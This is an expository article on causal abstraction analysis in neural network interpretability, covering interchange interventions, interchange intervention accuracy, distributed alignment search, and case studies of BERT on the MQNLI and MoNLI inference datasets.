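# Case studies of causal structure in neural networks that reason over language and images

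## How can one test whether a network follows a particular procedure?

A neural network is a program whose inner workings nobody designs in detail. It consists of simple numerical units, called neurons, that pass weighted sums of their values to one another. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right outputs on a large number of examples. Anyone who has the trained network can read every weight and intermediate value, but reading millions or billions of numbers does not explain how the network gets from a question to an answer. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability look for such explanations.

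Causal abstraction analysis is one way to test whether a network follows a particular procedure. A researcher guesses at a short procedure that would solve the task, writes it as a small causal model, and then swaps internal states of the network between inputs to see whether its outputs change as the causal model predicts. *Uncovering and inducing interpretable causal structure in deep learning models* (Geiger, 2023), a Stanford University doctoral thesis, gathered early case studies of this kind on networks that reason over language and images.

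Many of the networks in these studies are transformers, the design behind nearly all recent language models. A transformer handles text or images in units called tokens, each a piece of text or a patch of an image. The word "camembert", for example, might enter a language model as "cam", "emb" and "ert". The network processes tokens through a stack of layers, each of which computes new values from the results of the previous layer. For each token, the network keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare the residual stream to an addressable memory that components of the network read from and write to. When researchers swap an internal state, it is often the residual stream of one token after one layer.

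### Same answers, different steps

Even the task of adding three numbers shows why a network's answers alone are weak evidence of the procedure it follows. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) wrote out by hand two small networks, A and B, that take in x, y and z and return their sum. Each has three neurons between input and output.

In network A, neuron 1 holds x + y, neuron 2 holds x + y + z, and neuron 3 holds z. The output copies neuron 2 and gives the others a weight of zero. In network B, neuron 1 holds x + y, neuron 2 holds z, and neuron 3 holds another copy of x + y. The output adds neurons 1 and 2 and ignores neuron 3. Both networks compute x + y + z correctly on every input, so comparing their outputs can't distinguish them, but only network B adds x to y and then adds z to the partial sum.

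For years, researchers mostly looked inside networks with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read some property from a network's internal states. A probe can show that information is present in those states, but not that the network uses it. In network A, the simplest probe, which just reports a neuron's value, recovers x + y from neuron 1 with perfect accuracy, even though that neuron has no effect on the output. In network B, a probe is perfectly accurate on both neurons 1 and 3, although the network uses only one of them.

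In an analogy from Millière and Buckner, someone throws block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. They also cite three conditions that philosophers commonly require for a state to represent a feature: it carries information about the feature, it influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and it can misrepresent the feature. Standard probes give evidence only for the first condition.

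Trained networks show the same gap. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early transformer language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then looked for the logical relation between the object phrases of the two sentences. Probes could read that relation at nearly every location examined. When the researchers swapped states instead, they found that only a few of those locations passed the relation on to the answer.

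Two other common tools measure causes but do not establish what a neuron computes. Suppose a researcher switches off neuron 1 of network B while the network adds 1, 2 and 3. The output drops from 6 to 3, which shows that the neuron matters, but the drop alone does not establish that it carries x + y. Attribution methods go a little further and score each neuron by how much it adds to the output. The 2021 paper gives the example of a network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2 using two neurons, one holding 3 + 4 and the other 5 + 2. Integrated gradients, a standard attribution method, gives both neurons a score of 7, which does not show which numbers each neuron combines.

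### Causal models and interchange interventions

To test whether a network follows a procedure, a researcher must first state the procedure precisely, as a causal model. A causal model is a set of variables and rules that compute each variable from others. For the addition task, the model has inputs x, y and z, two intermediate variables S1 = x + y and w = z, and an output S2 = S1 + w. A neural network is also a causal model, with neurons as the variables and weighted sums as the rules, so a researcher can run the same experiment on the network and the hypothesized procedure.

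In that experiment, called an intervention, one sets a variable to a chosen value instead of computing it by its usual rule, then runs the rest of the computation. If the addition model receives (1, 2, 3) and one sets S1 to 20, the model returns 23.

An interchange intervention replaces a value in the run on one input, the base, with the corresponding value from the run on another input, the source. For example, the base (1, 2, 3) gives S1 = 3 and the answer 6, while the source (4, 5, 6) gives S1 = 9 and the answer 15. When the source's S1 replaces the base's, the model returns 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the right answer to either input.

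Doing the same to the network requires an alignment, a hypothesis about which part of the network holds each variable. Suppose the alignment assigns S1 to neuron 1. The researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the value of neuron 1. The researcher then runs the network on (1, 2, 3), replaces neuron 1's value with the recorded one during the run, and reads the output. The table gives the results for each neuron of both networks.

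| Neuron swapped | Held in network A | Output of A after swap | Held in network B | Output of B after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x + y | 6 | x + y | 12 |
| 2 | x + y + z | 15 | z | 9 |
| 3 | z | 6 | x + y | 6 |

Only neuron 1 of network B gives the output of 12 that the model predicts for S1. The output stays at 6 for both neuron 1 of network A, where the probe did well, and the spare copy of the partial sum in B.

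However, a single pair of inputs can be misleading. Swapping w in the causal model gives 1 + 2 + 6 = 9, and swapping neuron 2 of B also gives 9. But a neuron that held only x would give 9 too (4 + 2 + 3), as would one that held only y, because each number in this source is three more than the corresponding number in the base. With (4, 5, 7) as the source, a neuron that holds z gives 10, while one that holds only x or y still gives 9. Researchers test many pairs to rule out such coincidences.

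The conference talk *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, 2023) stressed that an interchange intervention always replaces a state with a value that the network itself produces on some real input, unlike adding noise to the state or pushing it in some direction. Many papers call this operation activation patching, but others also use the term for deleting a state or altering it in arbitrary ways.

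### When the model counts as an abstraction

A causal model is a causal abstraction of a network when interventions on the model and matching interventions on the network always have the same effect. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out the formal version. An alignment has two parts. It assigns to each variable of the causal model its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups, and it leaves the remaining neurons in a group that the model simply forgets. It also supplies a translation, τ, which turns values of those neurons into values of the variables. For a network N and a causal model C, abstraction then requires that

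τ( N(x; I ← i) ) = C( τ(x); τ(I ← i) )

for every input x and every intervention I ← i that τ can translate. One may intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the input and the intervention and run the causal model. Both routes have to end in the same place.

The way people use the network makes clear how to translate its inputs and outputs. The researcher has to construct the translation for the states in between, by matching the state that the network produces on each input with the value that the causal model computes on that input. This can fail if, for example, neuron 1 keeps only the last digit of x + y. The pairs (0, 0) and (5, 5) would then leave it in the same state, although S1 is 0 for the first pair and 10 for the second. No consistent translation would exist, so the abstraction would not hold under that alignment.

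The causal model can be simpler than the network because the definition does not require it to copy the network's wiring. Every neuron in a layer may receive input from every neuron in the layer before, while S1 in the causal model depends only on x and y. A location aligned with S1 may also correlate with z, as long as swapping in its value from another input never makes that input's z affect the answer.

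### Scoring a partial match

Networks trained on realistic tasks hardly ever match a causal model on every pair, so researchers report a proportion. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts. For n pairs of a base b and a source s, with variable X aligned to location L,

IIA = (1/n) × Σ 1{ N(b; L ← s) = C(b; X ← s) }

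Here N(b; L ← s) is the network's answer on the base after replacing its state at L with the state at L from the source run. C(b; X ← s) is the causal model's answer after the same swap of X. The term in braces is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. A researcher can also swap several variables at once, each from its own source.

With digits from 0 to 9, the addition task has 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs. Network B, with S1 at neuron 1, scores 100 per cent over all the pairs. In network A the same swap never changes the output, so the prediction is correct only for the 6.7 per cent of pairs whose partial sums are equal. Both networks still add perfectly. If every source were identical to its base, the swaps would change nothing and IIA would reduce to ordinary accuracy on the task. For this reason, a tutorial from the Stanford AI Lab recommends IIA as a stricter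 test than behaviour alone, especially for a network that will receive inputs unlike those it was tested on.

### A variable spread over two neurons

Everything so far assumes that a variable sits in neurons of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a network with two hidden neurons to show how that assumption goes wrong. The task is logical conjunction: answer "true" if both inputs are true, and "false" otherwise. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes

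h1 = x1 cos 20° − x2 sin 20°

h2 = x1 sin 20° + x2 cos 20°

output = h1 + h2 − 1.8

and answers "true" if the output is positive. It gets all four inputs right.

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | +0.08 | true |

The natural causal model has a variable V1 that copies the first input, a variable V2 that copies the second, and an output that is true when both are. The natural alignment matches V1 to h1 and V2 to h2. Suppose we run the base input (0, 1) but replace V1's value with its value for the source input (1, 1). In the causal model, V1 becomes true and V2 is already true, so the output changes to "true". In the network, h1 becomes 0.60 and h2 stays at 0.94, so the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.80 = −0.26, which means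 "false". The causal model is therefore not an abstraction of the network under this alignment.

Turning x1 on adds 0.94 to h1 and 0.34 to h2. The swap transferred the change in h1 but not the change in h2. The missing 0.34 is exactly the difference between −0.26 and the +0.08 that the network gives on (1, 1). The swap also put the network into a state, (0.60, 0.94), that none of the four inputs produces.

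The two hidden neurons hold the two inputs in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees. Tilting it back gives new coordinates:

y1 = h1 cos 20° + h2 sin 20°

y2 = −h1 sin 20° + h2 cos 20°

Algebra confirms that y1 = x1 and y2 = x2. So the researcher rotates the base and source states, copies y1 from source to base, and rotates the result back before the network continues. For the pair above, the base state in the new coordinates is (0, 1) and the source state is (1, 1). After the swap, the base state is (1, 1), which rotates back to h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28. The output is +0.08, "true", as the causal model predicts. The output also matches the prediction for every other pair, so IIA is 100 per cent. The network is the same in both experiments, and the first failed because the researcher described its state in the wrong coordinates.

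The first alignment is wrong, yet its IIA is 15/16, or 94 per cent, because swapping h1 gives the wrong answer on only one of the sixteen pairs of base and source, the one just worked through. A neuron that the output ignored would still score 12/16, since the swap should leave the answer unchanged in twelve of the pairs, so an IIA figure means little without this baseline for the same pairs. On the four pairs where the swap should change the answer, h1 is right three times. Geiger and colleagues concentrated on pairs of this kind in their 2021 study of BERT.

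A localist alignment matches each variable to its own set of neurons, while a distributed alignment matches variables to directions that span multiple neurons. The idea of distributed representation goes back to the 1980s, when connectionists including Paul Smolensky, David Rumelhart and James McClelland argued that one neuron may help encode several concepts and one concept may be encoded across many neurons. If a network represents concepts this way, a localist search can miss a procedure that the network does follow.

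### Learning the rotation

The correct angle is visible in the weights of the conjunction network, but not in those of a real network. Researchers in the early studies did not look for an angle and instead tested groups of neurons one after another. A single token's vector in BERT has 768 entries, which makes 2 to the power of 768 possible groups at each location, so they tested a few hand-picked candidates or used probes and attribution scores to narrow the choices. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the 2023 paper, replaces that search with gradient descent, the same procedure of small corrective steps that trains the networks.

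1. Take a network that already performs the task and freeze its weights. Nothing inside it changes from here on.
2. Draw pairs of base and source inputs, pick the variable to swap, and let the causal model compute the answer that should result. That answer becomes the training label for the pair.
3. Choose a place in the network, such as the residual stream of one token after one layer, and decide how many dimensions, k, the variable may occupy there.
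4. Start from some initial rotation. Run the network on base and source, rotate both states, copy the k chosen dimensions from source to base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
5. Compare the network's output with the label, using a loss that grows as the probability of the labelled answer falls. Adjust the rotation slightly so as to lower the loss, and repeat over many pairs.
6. Measure IIA under the rotation that results, then do the whole thing again for other places and other values of k.

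The conjunction network shows why the fifth step uses a smooth loss instead of IIA. For the awkward pair above, the output is −0.26 at a rotation of 0 degrees, −0.06 at 10 degrees and +0.08 at 20 degrees. The answer changes to "true" only at about 14 degrees. Below that angle, the share of correct answers for this pair stays at zero, so a method that works by small improvements cannot use it to tell which way to rotate. The output rises throughout, so a loss that depends on it can guide the method even below 14 degrees.

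One need not learn the whole rotation, only the k directions that hold the variable. Current work on large language models does it this way. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, learns a matrix R with one column for each direction, where the columns have length one and stand at right angles to each other. The new state is then

h′ = h(b) + R Rᵀ ( h(s) − h(b) )

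which takes the difference between the source state and the base state, keeps the part that lies along the chosen directions, and adds that part to the base. Everything at right angles to them stays as it was.

Gradient descent finds the rotation, but the researcher still has to choose the site and the number of dimensions. *PLOT* (2026) describes DAS as expressive and accurate, but points to the computation needed to fit and test an alignment at many sites. It proposes a way to find the site with less computation.

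A rotation is only one kind of alignment map, a function that re-expresses an internal state so that parts of it can match variables. Formally, any invertible function qualifies. Choosing rotations assumes that networks store variables along straight directions, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues (2025) leave that open, citing simple recurrent networks whose "onion" representations no rotation can separate. The drawback of more flexible maps is that they make it easier to find a match in any network at all. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that even with rotations, a high IIA is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the network.

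### Where the approach comes from

The theory is older than its use on neural networks. The 2025 paper traces the idea of grouping a detailed model's variables into those of a coarser one to Herbert Simon and Albert Ando in 1961. Between 2016 and 2019, Krzysztof Chalupka, Paul Rubenstein, Sander Beckers, Joseph Halpern and others worked out when a coarse causal model is faithful to a detailed one, and early applications included the weather. In 2020, Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts applied interchange interventions to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. That same year, Jesse Vig and colleagues used similar interventions to trace gender bias through a language model. The Stanford group's 2021 paper connected interchange interventions to the formal theory. A 2022 paper added IIA and interchange intervention training, which uses these interventions to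 train a network to have a chosen structure, and DAS followed in 2023. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits another 2023 paper, by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, with making interchange interventions practical on large language models.

Geiger's thesis, also from 2023, divided this work into an analysis mode, which looks for causal structure in a trained network, and a training mode, which instills that structure through training. The 2025 paper, in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, restated the theory generally enough to cover distributed variables. It also described many other interpretability methods, including ablation, sparse autoencoders and activation steering, as special cases of causal abstraction.

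## Do networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another compute the steps of the logic?

In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Researchers usually take examples from ordinary text and human annotators. The MNLI corpus, for instance, part of the language-understanding benchmark *GLUE* (2018), draws its premises from ten sources, including fiction, government reports and transcribed speech. People use many kinds of knowledge about words and the world to judge such sentences. Nobody can write down a short procedure that yields all their labels, so there is no obvious causal model to test.

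*Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) introduced Multiply Quantified NLI (MQNLI), an artificial dataset that does have such a procedure. The 2021 study of BERT used MQNLI to look for the steps of the procedure inside trained networks.

### A dataset with a known procedure

Every MQNLI sentence has nine slots: a quantifier, an adjective and a noun for the subject, then a negation, an adverb and a verb, then another quantifier, adjective and noun for the object. The quantifiers are "every", "not every", "some" and "no". Each adjective, noun, adverb and verb slot has 100 possible words. Modifiers and negation are optional, and a special token fills any empty slot, so each slot always has the same position in the sentence.

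The template allows more than 10^26 pairs of sentences. If the premise and hypothesis have different words in the same slot, those words are always unrelated, so the task doesn't require facts such as bakers being people. All the difficulty comes from the way quantifiers, negation and modifiers combine. Since 98 per cent of randomly drawn pairs would be neutral, the researchers sampled equal numbers of pairs for each of the three labels.

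The procedure that solves the task is a form of natural logic, which reasons directly on phrases instead of translating them into formulas. It compares each phrase of the premise with the matching phrase of the hypothesis and assigns the pair one of seven relations that Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning defined in 2009.

| Relation | What the two phrases cover | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The same things | couch, sofa |
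| Entailment | The first falls within the second | crow, bird |
| Reverse entailment | The second falls within the first | bird, crow |
| Negation | No overlap, and together they cover everything | human, nonhuman |
| Alternation | No overlap, and some things fall outside both | cat, dog |
| Cover | Some overlap, and together they cover everything | animal, nonhuman |
| Independence | Any other case | hungry, hippo |

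The same relations apply to whole sentences if each sentence is treated as the set of situations in which it is true. A pair of sentences is labeled "entailment" if its relation is equivalence or entailment, "contradiction" if it is negation or alternation, and "neutral" if it is any of the other three.

The procedure moves up a tree from words to sentences. Geiger and colleagues illustrated this with the premise "every tall kid happily kicks every rock" and the hypothesis "no tall kid does not kick some large rock". In MQNLI, word order fixes the scope of the operators, so "does not kick some large rock" means that the kid kicks no large rock.

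| Phrase in the premise | Phrase in the hypothesis | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| tall kid | tall kid | Equivalence |
| happily kicks | kicks | Entailment |
| rock | large rock | Reverse entailment |
| happily kicks every rock | kicks some large rock | Entailment |
| happily kicks every rock | does not kick some large rock | Alternation |
| the whole premise | the whole hypothesis | Entailment |

Each row after the third uses the relations above it and a rule for the new words. For example, "every" reverses the direction of entailment between the nouns that follow it, while "some" preserves it. MacCartney and Manning's rules handled one quantifier at a time, so they give wrong results when the two sentences use different quantifiers. Their system would classify "some dog eats" and "every dog does not eat" as independent, although exactly one of them must be true. The 2019 paper therefore added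 rules for pairs of quantifiers, sixteen in all.

This tree is the causal model. Its inputs are the words of both sentences, its output is the label, and its intermediate variables are the relations between phrases. The researchers produced the dataset's labels separately, by translating every sentence pair into first-order logic and running an automated theorem prover. They also checked that a simple learner can solve the task perfectly by filling in the tree's rules from training examples.

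### Swapping one relation

Suppose the base input has the premise "every baker eats bread" and the hypothesis "every angry baker eats bread". In MQNLI, both sentences would also have a quantifier before "bread", but this doesn't affect the example. Angry bakers are a subset of bakers, so the relation between the two subject noun phrases is reverse entailment. "Every" reverses this relation, so the label is "entailment", because if all bakers eat bread, angry bakers do too.

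The source swaps the two noun phrases, so its premise is "every angry baker eats bread" and its hypothesis is "every baker eats bread". The first noun phrase now entails the second, "every" again reverses the relation, and the label is "neutral" because bakers who aren't angry may not eat bread.

When we run the tree on the base but set the noun phrase relation to its value in the source, "every" receives entailment instead of reverse entailment, and the label changes to "neutral". If some vector in a network holds this relation, replacing it with the vector from the source run should change the network's answer in the same way.

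This pair does not show whether the swapped vector holds the relation or the final answer, because the source's own label is also "neutral" and either would produce the same change. A source with the premise "some angry baker eats bread" and the hypothesis "some baker eats bread" distinguishes the two. The noun phrase relation is still entailment, but "some" preserves it, so the source's label is "entailment", the same as the base's. After the swap, the tree still predicts "neutral". Copying the answer to either input would give "entailment", so to predict "neutral" a network has to combine the source's relation with the base's "every".

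### How well the networks do the task

Geiger and colleagues designed their hardest split of the MQNLI data so that memorising common combinations of words would not be enough to answer the questions, but the training examples would still contain everything needed to learn the rules.

They explained the idea with the eight statements of the form "if A then B", where A is true or false and B is a truth value with or without a "not" in front. Four well-chosen statements cover every combination of truth values for "if-then" and both truth values for "not". A learner that works out whether the second half is true and then applies "if-then" can solve the remaining four, but one that memorises whole statements can't, because it has never seen them. The MQNLI training set likewise shows each rule with every relation it can receive, but only in some of the contexts where that relation can occur.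 It contains 500,000 examples, and the test set contains 10,000.

Four standard networks of the time, including two that read the sentences word by word, scored between 47 and 54 per cent in the 2019 experiments, where guessing would give about 33 per cent. Two networks with the tree built in scored 80.2 and 90.3 per cent. During training, all six received labels for the smaller phrases as well as the whole sentences, and all six failed on this split without the phrase labels. The researchers blamed the standard networks' architecture. Three of the four compress each sentence into a single vector before comparing the two, whereas natural logic requires comparing the sentences phrase by phrase. The researchers suggested that a general-purpose network might one day learn to do this without a built-in tree.

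In the 2021 study, BERT scored 88.5 per cent on the hard test split, close to the 90.3 per cent of the better tree-shaped network. A BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in both directions, scored 46.3 per cent. The study described BERT's performance as state of the art, although its table of results omits the tree-shaped network's score.

A network that followed the tree exactly would answer every test example correctly, so these scores rule out a complete match for both networks without any need to swap states. The remaining question was whether BERT computes some of the tree's relations, and on how many inputs.

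### A million swaps for each location

The Stanford group's 2020 study used a simpler NLI task, with single-word relations and negation. MQNLI has many more intermediate variables. Each test in the 2021 study paired one of these variables with one location in the network, such as BERT's vector for one word at one layer. The researchers took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and paired every example as base with every example as source, which gave a million pairs.

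The score for a location is the size of the largest group of examples that are all consistent with one another, rather than an average such as IIA. Each example is a point in a graph, and a line joins two points if the swaps in both directions give the predicted label. The group is then the largest clique, meaning the largest set of points in which every two are joined. Every swap within a clique works, so on those inputs the network matches the causal model without exception, at least for the one variable under test.

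The average success rate can be the same whether swaps succeed in a consistent pattern or on scattered pairs. Suppose the 1,000 examples fall into two groups of 500, and swaps work within each group but never between them. About half of all pairs succeed, and the largest clique has 500 members. If half of the pairs succeed at random instead, the largest clique has only about 15 members. In the first case, the causal model describes the network well on an identifiable half of the inputs, and researchers can then study what those inputs have in common. Researchers have since tried to find rules that separate the inputs on which a causal model holds from the rest.

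A large clique can arise even at a location where the network doesn't compute the relation between two noun phrases. MQNLI balances this relation over four values: equivalence, entailment, reverse entailment and independence. If all four are equally common among the 1,000 examples, each is shared by 250 examples. The causal model predicts no change for swaps among those 250, so even a location that the network ignores would have a clique of at least 250. The study therefore focuses on swaps that should change the label.

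### Where BERT holds the relation

The study found the best match for the relation between the two object noun phrases at BERT's fourth layer, in the vector for the premise's object adjective. If the premise ends in "some fresh bread", this is the vector for "fresh". If the premise has no object adjective, it is the vector for the token that fills the empty slot.

The relation depends on four words, two in the premise and two in the hypothesis. A vector that starts as the representation of one adjective can hold the relation only if the first four layers have added information about the other three words. The later layers must also combine the relation with the quantifiers and the verb, or the swaps would not change the label as the tree predicts. This is good evidence that BERT computes an intermediate result like the one in the tree, rather than merely associating whole sentences with labels.

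In the BiLSTM, the researchers found no such structure.

Probes were a poor guide to where to intervene in BERT because they could decode the relation almost everywhere. Each layer of a transformer lets tokens exchange information, so information about one phrase can easily spread to the vectors of many words, and later layers do not necessarily use it from all of them.

Integrated gradients, the study's other comparison method, would not show whether the network computes the steps of the logic either. In the baker example, a vector could score high because it encodes the relation between the noun phrases, the effect of "every" or the finished answer.

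### What "partially realises" means

The study concluded that BERT partially realises the natural logic procedure. The word "partially" covers two separate limits.

Testing intermediate relations separately may not show whether BERT computes one from another, as the tree does. Each test kept a single intermediate relation in the causal model and treated the rest of the tree as one large step from that relation and the remaining words to the label. Suppose BERT passes a test for the object noun phrase relation and another for the relation between the verb phrases. The tree computes the second from the first, but BERT might compute both directly from the words and use each in its own way. To check the connection, one would have to swap the first relation and see whether the second changes as the tree predicts.

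The result is also limited to certain inputs. A clique covers only some of the 1,000 examples, all of which BERT answered correctly, so the result doesn't show what BERT does on the 11.5 per cent of test examples that it gets wrong. It may compute the right relations and combine them badly, or it may use some other procedure. Geiger and colleagues later trained BERT to follow the tree more closely, instead of only searching for what it had learned by itself.

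### What a failed search leaves open

The researchers tested only hand-picked locations. Nine slots in each of two sentences, across BERT's twelve layers, give at least 216 word vectors, and testing each one takes a million swaps. The Stanford AI Lab tutorial acknowledges that testing the wrong alignments can miss real causal structure.

This weakens the negative finding for the BiLSTM more than the positive one for BERT. If swaps at one location repeatedly change the label as predicted, the untested locations hardly matter. Failed swaps are harder to interpret, because the relation may be missing or may be stored somewhere the researchers didn't test. It may also occupy only a few directions within a vector that also holds other information. Swapping the whole vector would then transfer too much, and finding the relation would require a method like DAS. The BiLSTM's low accuracy makes it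 likely that the network lacks much of the procedure, but it could still compute one or two relations but combine them wrongly.

A network might also store the relation twice, in the vectors for both the adjective and the noun. If either copy were enough to determine the answer, swapping one would change nothing, and a researcher who tested the two locations separately would wrongly reject both. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) examined the more general case, in which the effect of one location depends on the state of another. It compared swapping two locations together with swapping them one at a time, across 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two larger Qwen language models. In 171 runs, the mean square of the expected interaction was more than ten times as large under the joint swap.

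BERT's partial success also depends on its training data. MQNLI training covers every rule of the tree with every relation, which ordinary NLI corpora may not do. *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences in Neural NLI* (2021) used probes to test whether popular transformer models represent one ingredient of natural logic, whether the context of a phrase preserves or reverses entailment, as "some" and "every" respectively do for their nouns. Some well-known models systematically failed to represent this, and the same models reasoned poorly in contexts that reverse entailment. Results improved after extra training on HELP, a dataset about such contexts. Probe failures are more informative here than successes, because a network can hardly use a distinction that its states do not contain. However, a simple probe may miss a distinction that is present.

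*Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (2023) reached a compatible result by changing the input sentences instead of the models' internal states. The models it compared responded unreliably to whether a context reverses entailment and relied too heavily on the relation between the words inserted into that context. When "baker" is replaced with "angry baker", such a model would tend to give the same answer after "some" as after "every", and so get one of the two wrong.

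## Do networks represent a relation, or only the things related?

In the 2021 study, swapping one of BERT's vectors changed its answers as if the swap had replaced the relation between two noun phrases. The vector may encode the relation itself, such as "the first phrase entails the second", or it may encode both phrases and leave later layers to compare them.

A swap alone cannot show whether a location holds a relation or only the two phrases it relates. If the location holds both phrases, the swap brings in both from the source, and later layers compute the source's relation from them, so the output changes exactly as it would if the location held the relation itself. The difference matters most for unfamiliar items, because a network that records every match in the same way, whatever the items are, can apply the same later steps to items that were not in its training data.

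### Comparing two comparisons

In the hierarchical equality task, a network receives four objects, w, x, y and z, and outputs "true" if (w = x) = (y = z), meaning that both pairs match or neither does. For example, the answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) but "false" for (A, B, C, C). Psychologists have used versions of this task to study relational reasoning in humans and chimpanzees.

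*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a hand-built network that solves the task when each object is either 0 or 1. One neuron computes w − x and another computes x − w, with negative results set to 0. If w and x match, both neurons output 0, so their outputs don't show whether the objects were two 0s or two 1s. If w and x differ, one of the neurons outputs 1. Two more neurons do the same for y and z, and the remaining layers compare the results.

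In the 2023 DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues looked for something similar in a small three-layer feed-forward network that had learned the task from examples. Each object was a list of random numbers. After training on 1.92 million examples, the network answered every test example correctly, including those made of objects absent from training. The researchers then tried three causal models that each solve the task. The table shows the best IIA they found for each model. Guessing would give about 50 per cent.

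| What the causal model stores | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether w = x and whether y = z | 100% | 67% | 53% |
| Only whether w = x | 99% | 65% | 50% |
| Which object w is | 52% | 55% | 52% |

Rotation was essential. A search through groups of neurons reached only 60 per cent for the first causal model, and the unrotated alignment closest to the one DAS learned reached 73 per cent.

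These scores come from the same pairs of inputs that DAS used to fit the rotation, but the fit is unlikely to be a coincidence of those pairs. A rotation of the layer's 16 neurons has only 120 free parameters, and DAS fitted it to 640,000 pairs. Others have since rerun the experiment with non-linear alignment maps, which is relevant to the question of what a high score proves.

### Looking for the items inside the relation

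Even an IIA of 100 per cent does not show that the first layer holds the fact that w matches x. If a researcher swaps w and x in the input itself, before the network has computed anything, the network will still give the predicted answer every time, because it answers all inputs correctly. Judged by IIA alone, the raw input would therefore count as a representation of equality.

Geiger and colleagues therefore added a decomposition test, which searches for stored items inside the region that DAS has already found.

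1. Keep the first rotation fixed, so that the region stays the same.
2. Write a new causal model in which the intermediate variable is one of the items, such as the object w.
3. Learn a second rotation within the region. Swap only half of the region's dimensions, and train the rotation to produce the answers that the new causal model predicts.
4. Measure IIA. A high score means that the region contains the item as a separable part.

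Suppose the base is (A, B, C, C), which is false because only the second pair matches, and the source begins with B and D. If the region stores w and x separately, some part of it holds A, and the swap can replace A with B. The first pair then becomes (B, B), both pairs match, and the answer changes to "true". If the region stores only the result "different", the answer stays "false" after the swap, because the source's first pair is different too.

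For the equality network, the test scored between 50 and 51 per cent, no better than guessing. The test covered only one item and one way of dividing the region, so the region could still hold some information about the objects in a more complex form. But the researchers had also searched the whole first layer for w and found nothing above 52 per cent. This is good evidence that the network computes "same" or "different" in its first layer and passes on the result without the objects.

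### Entailment between words

The same test gave the opposite result for a language model. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) had introduced MoNLI (Monotonicity NLI), a dataset of 2,678 sentence pairs that differ in a single word. Each pair was made by replacing a noun in a sentence from SNLI, a large NLI corpus, with a more general or more specific one. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but the second sentence does not entail the first. Removing the "not" reverses the direction of entailment. About 45 per cent of the examples contain "not", and every pair appears in both orders, so half of the labels are "entailment" and half are "neutral".

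A program with one intermediate variable solves the task. It finds the relation between the two words, reverses it if the sentences contain "not", and returns the result.

BERT did not behave like this program when it was trained for NLI only on SNLI. It got 94.4 per cent of the examples without negation right, but just 2.2 per cent of those with negation, as if "not" made no difference. SNLI has only 38 examples with negation in both sentences. Adding MNLI, which has about 18,000, barely changed the result, so the researchers fine-tuned BERT on some of MoNLI's negated examples. The training examples used words such as "person" and "instrument", and the test examples used different ones, such as "dog" and "building". BERT then got 90.0 per cent of the negated test examples right and stayed at 90.5 per cent on SNLI. This suggests that it had learned to reverse the relation in general, but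 the researchers considered such behavioural evidence weak.

The researchers looked for the relation in 36 vectors, one for each of three tokens at each of BERT's twelve layers. The tokens were the two differing words and the special token at the start of the text, whose final vector BERT uses for its answer. Probes could decode the relation from 34 of the 36 vectors. Testing every pair of examples at every location would have taken almost 300 million swaps, so the researchers sampled some swaps at each location and chose the most promising location, the hypothesis's differing word at layer 3. They then ran all of the roughly 7 million possible swaps there.

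As in the later MQNLI study, Geiger and colleagues looked for groups of examples within which every swap worked. The largest groups had 98, 63, 47 and 37 members, far more than chance would produce. But the four groups together cover about 9 per cent of MoNLI, and the group of 98 uses just 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words. Geiger and colleagues took this narrow vocabulary as a sign that the group was semantically coherent. It is also consistent with the vector carrying information about particular words, which transfers badly to sentences about something else. They acknowledged that they might have missed larger groups, and that swapping whole vectors might be too coarse.

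### A perfect score with two words inside

DAS turned the partial match into a perfect one. In the 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model, which then answered every MoNLI example correctly. They searched the starting token's vector for two variables, one for negation and one for the relation between the words. At layer 9, IIA reached 100 per cent with 256 rotated dimensions for each variable. The best alignment without rotation scored 51 per cent.

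When the researchers ran the decomposition test, searching inside BERT's entailment region for the identity of one of the words, IIA was 97 to 98 per cent. They concluded that the region was a "data structure" containing two word identities. On this account, the program still correctly describes how BERT's answers depend on the two words, but BERT compares the words after layer 9 and may have no representation of entailment that is separate from them. Without the test, one would naturally conclude that BERT has worked out whether one word entails the other by layer 9.

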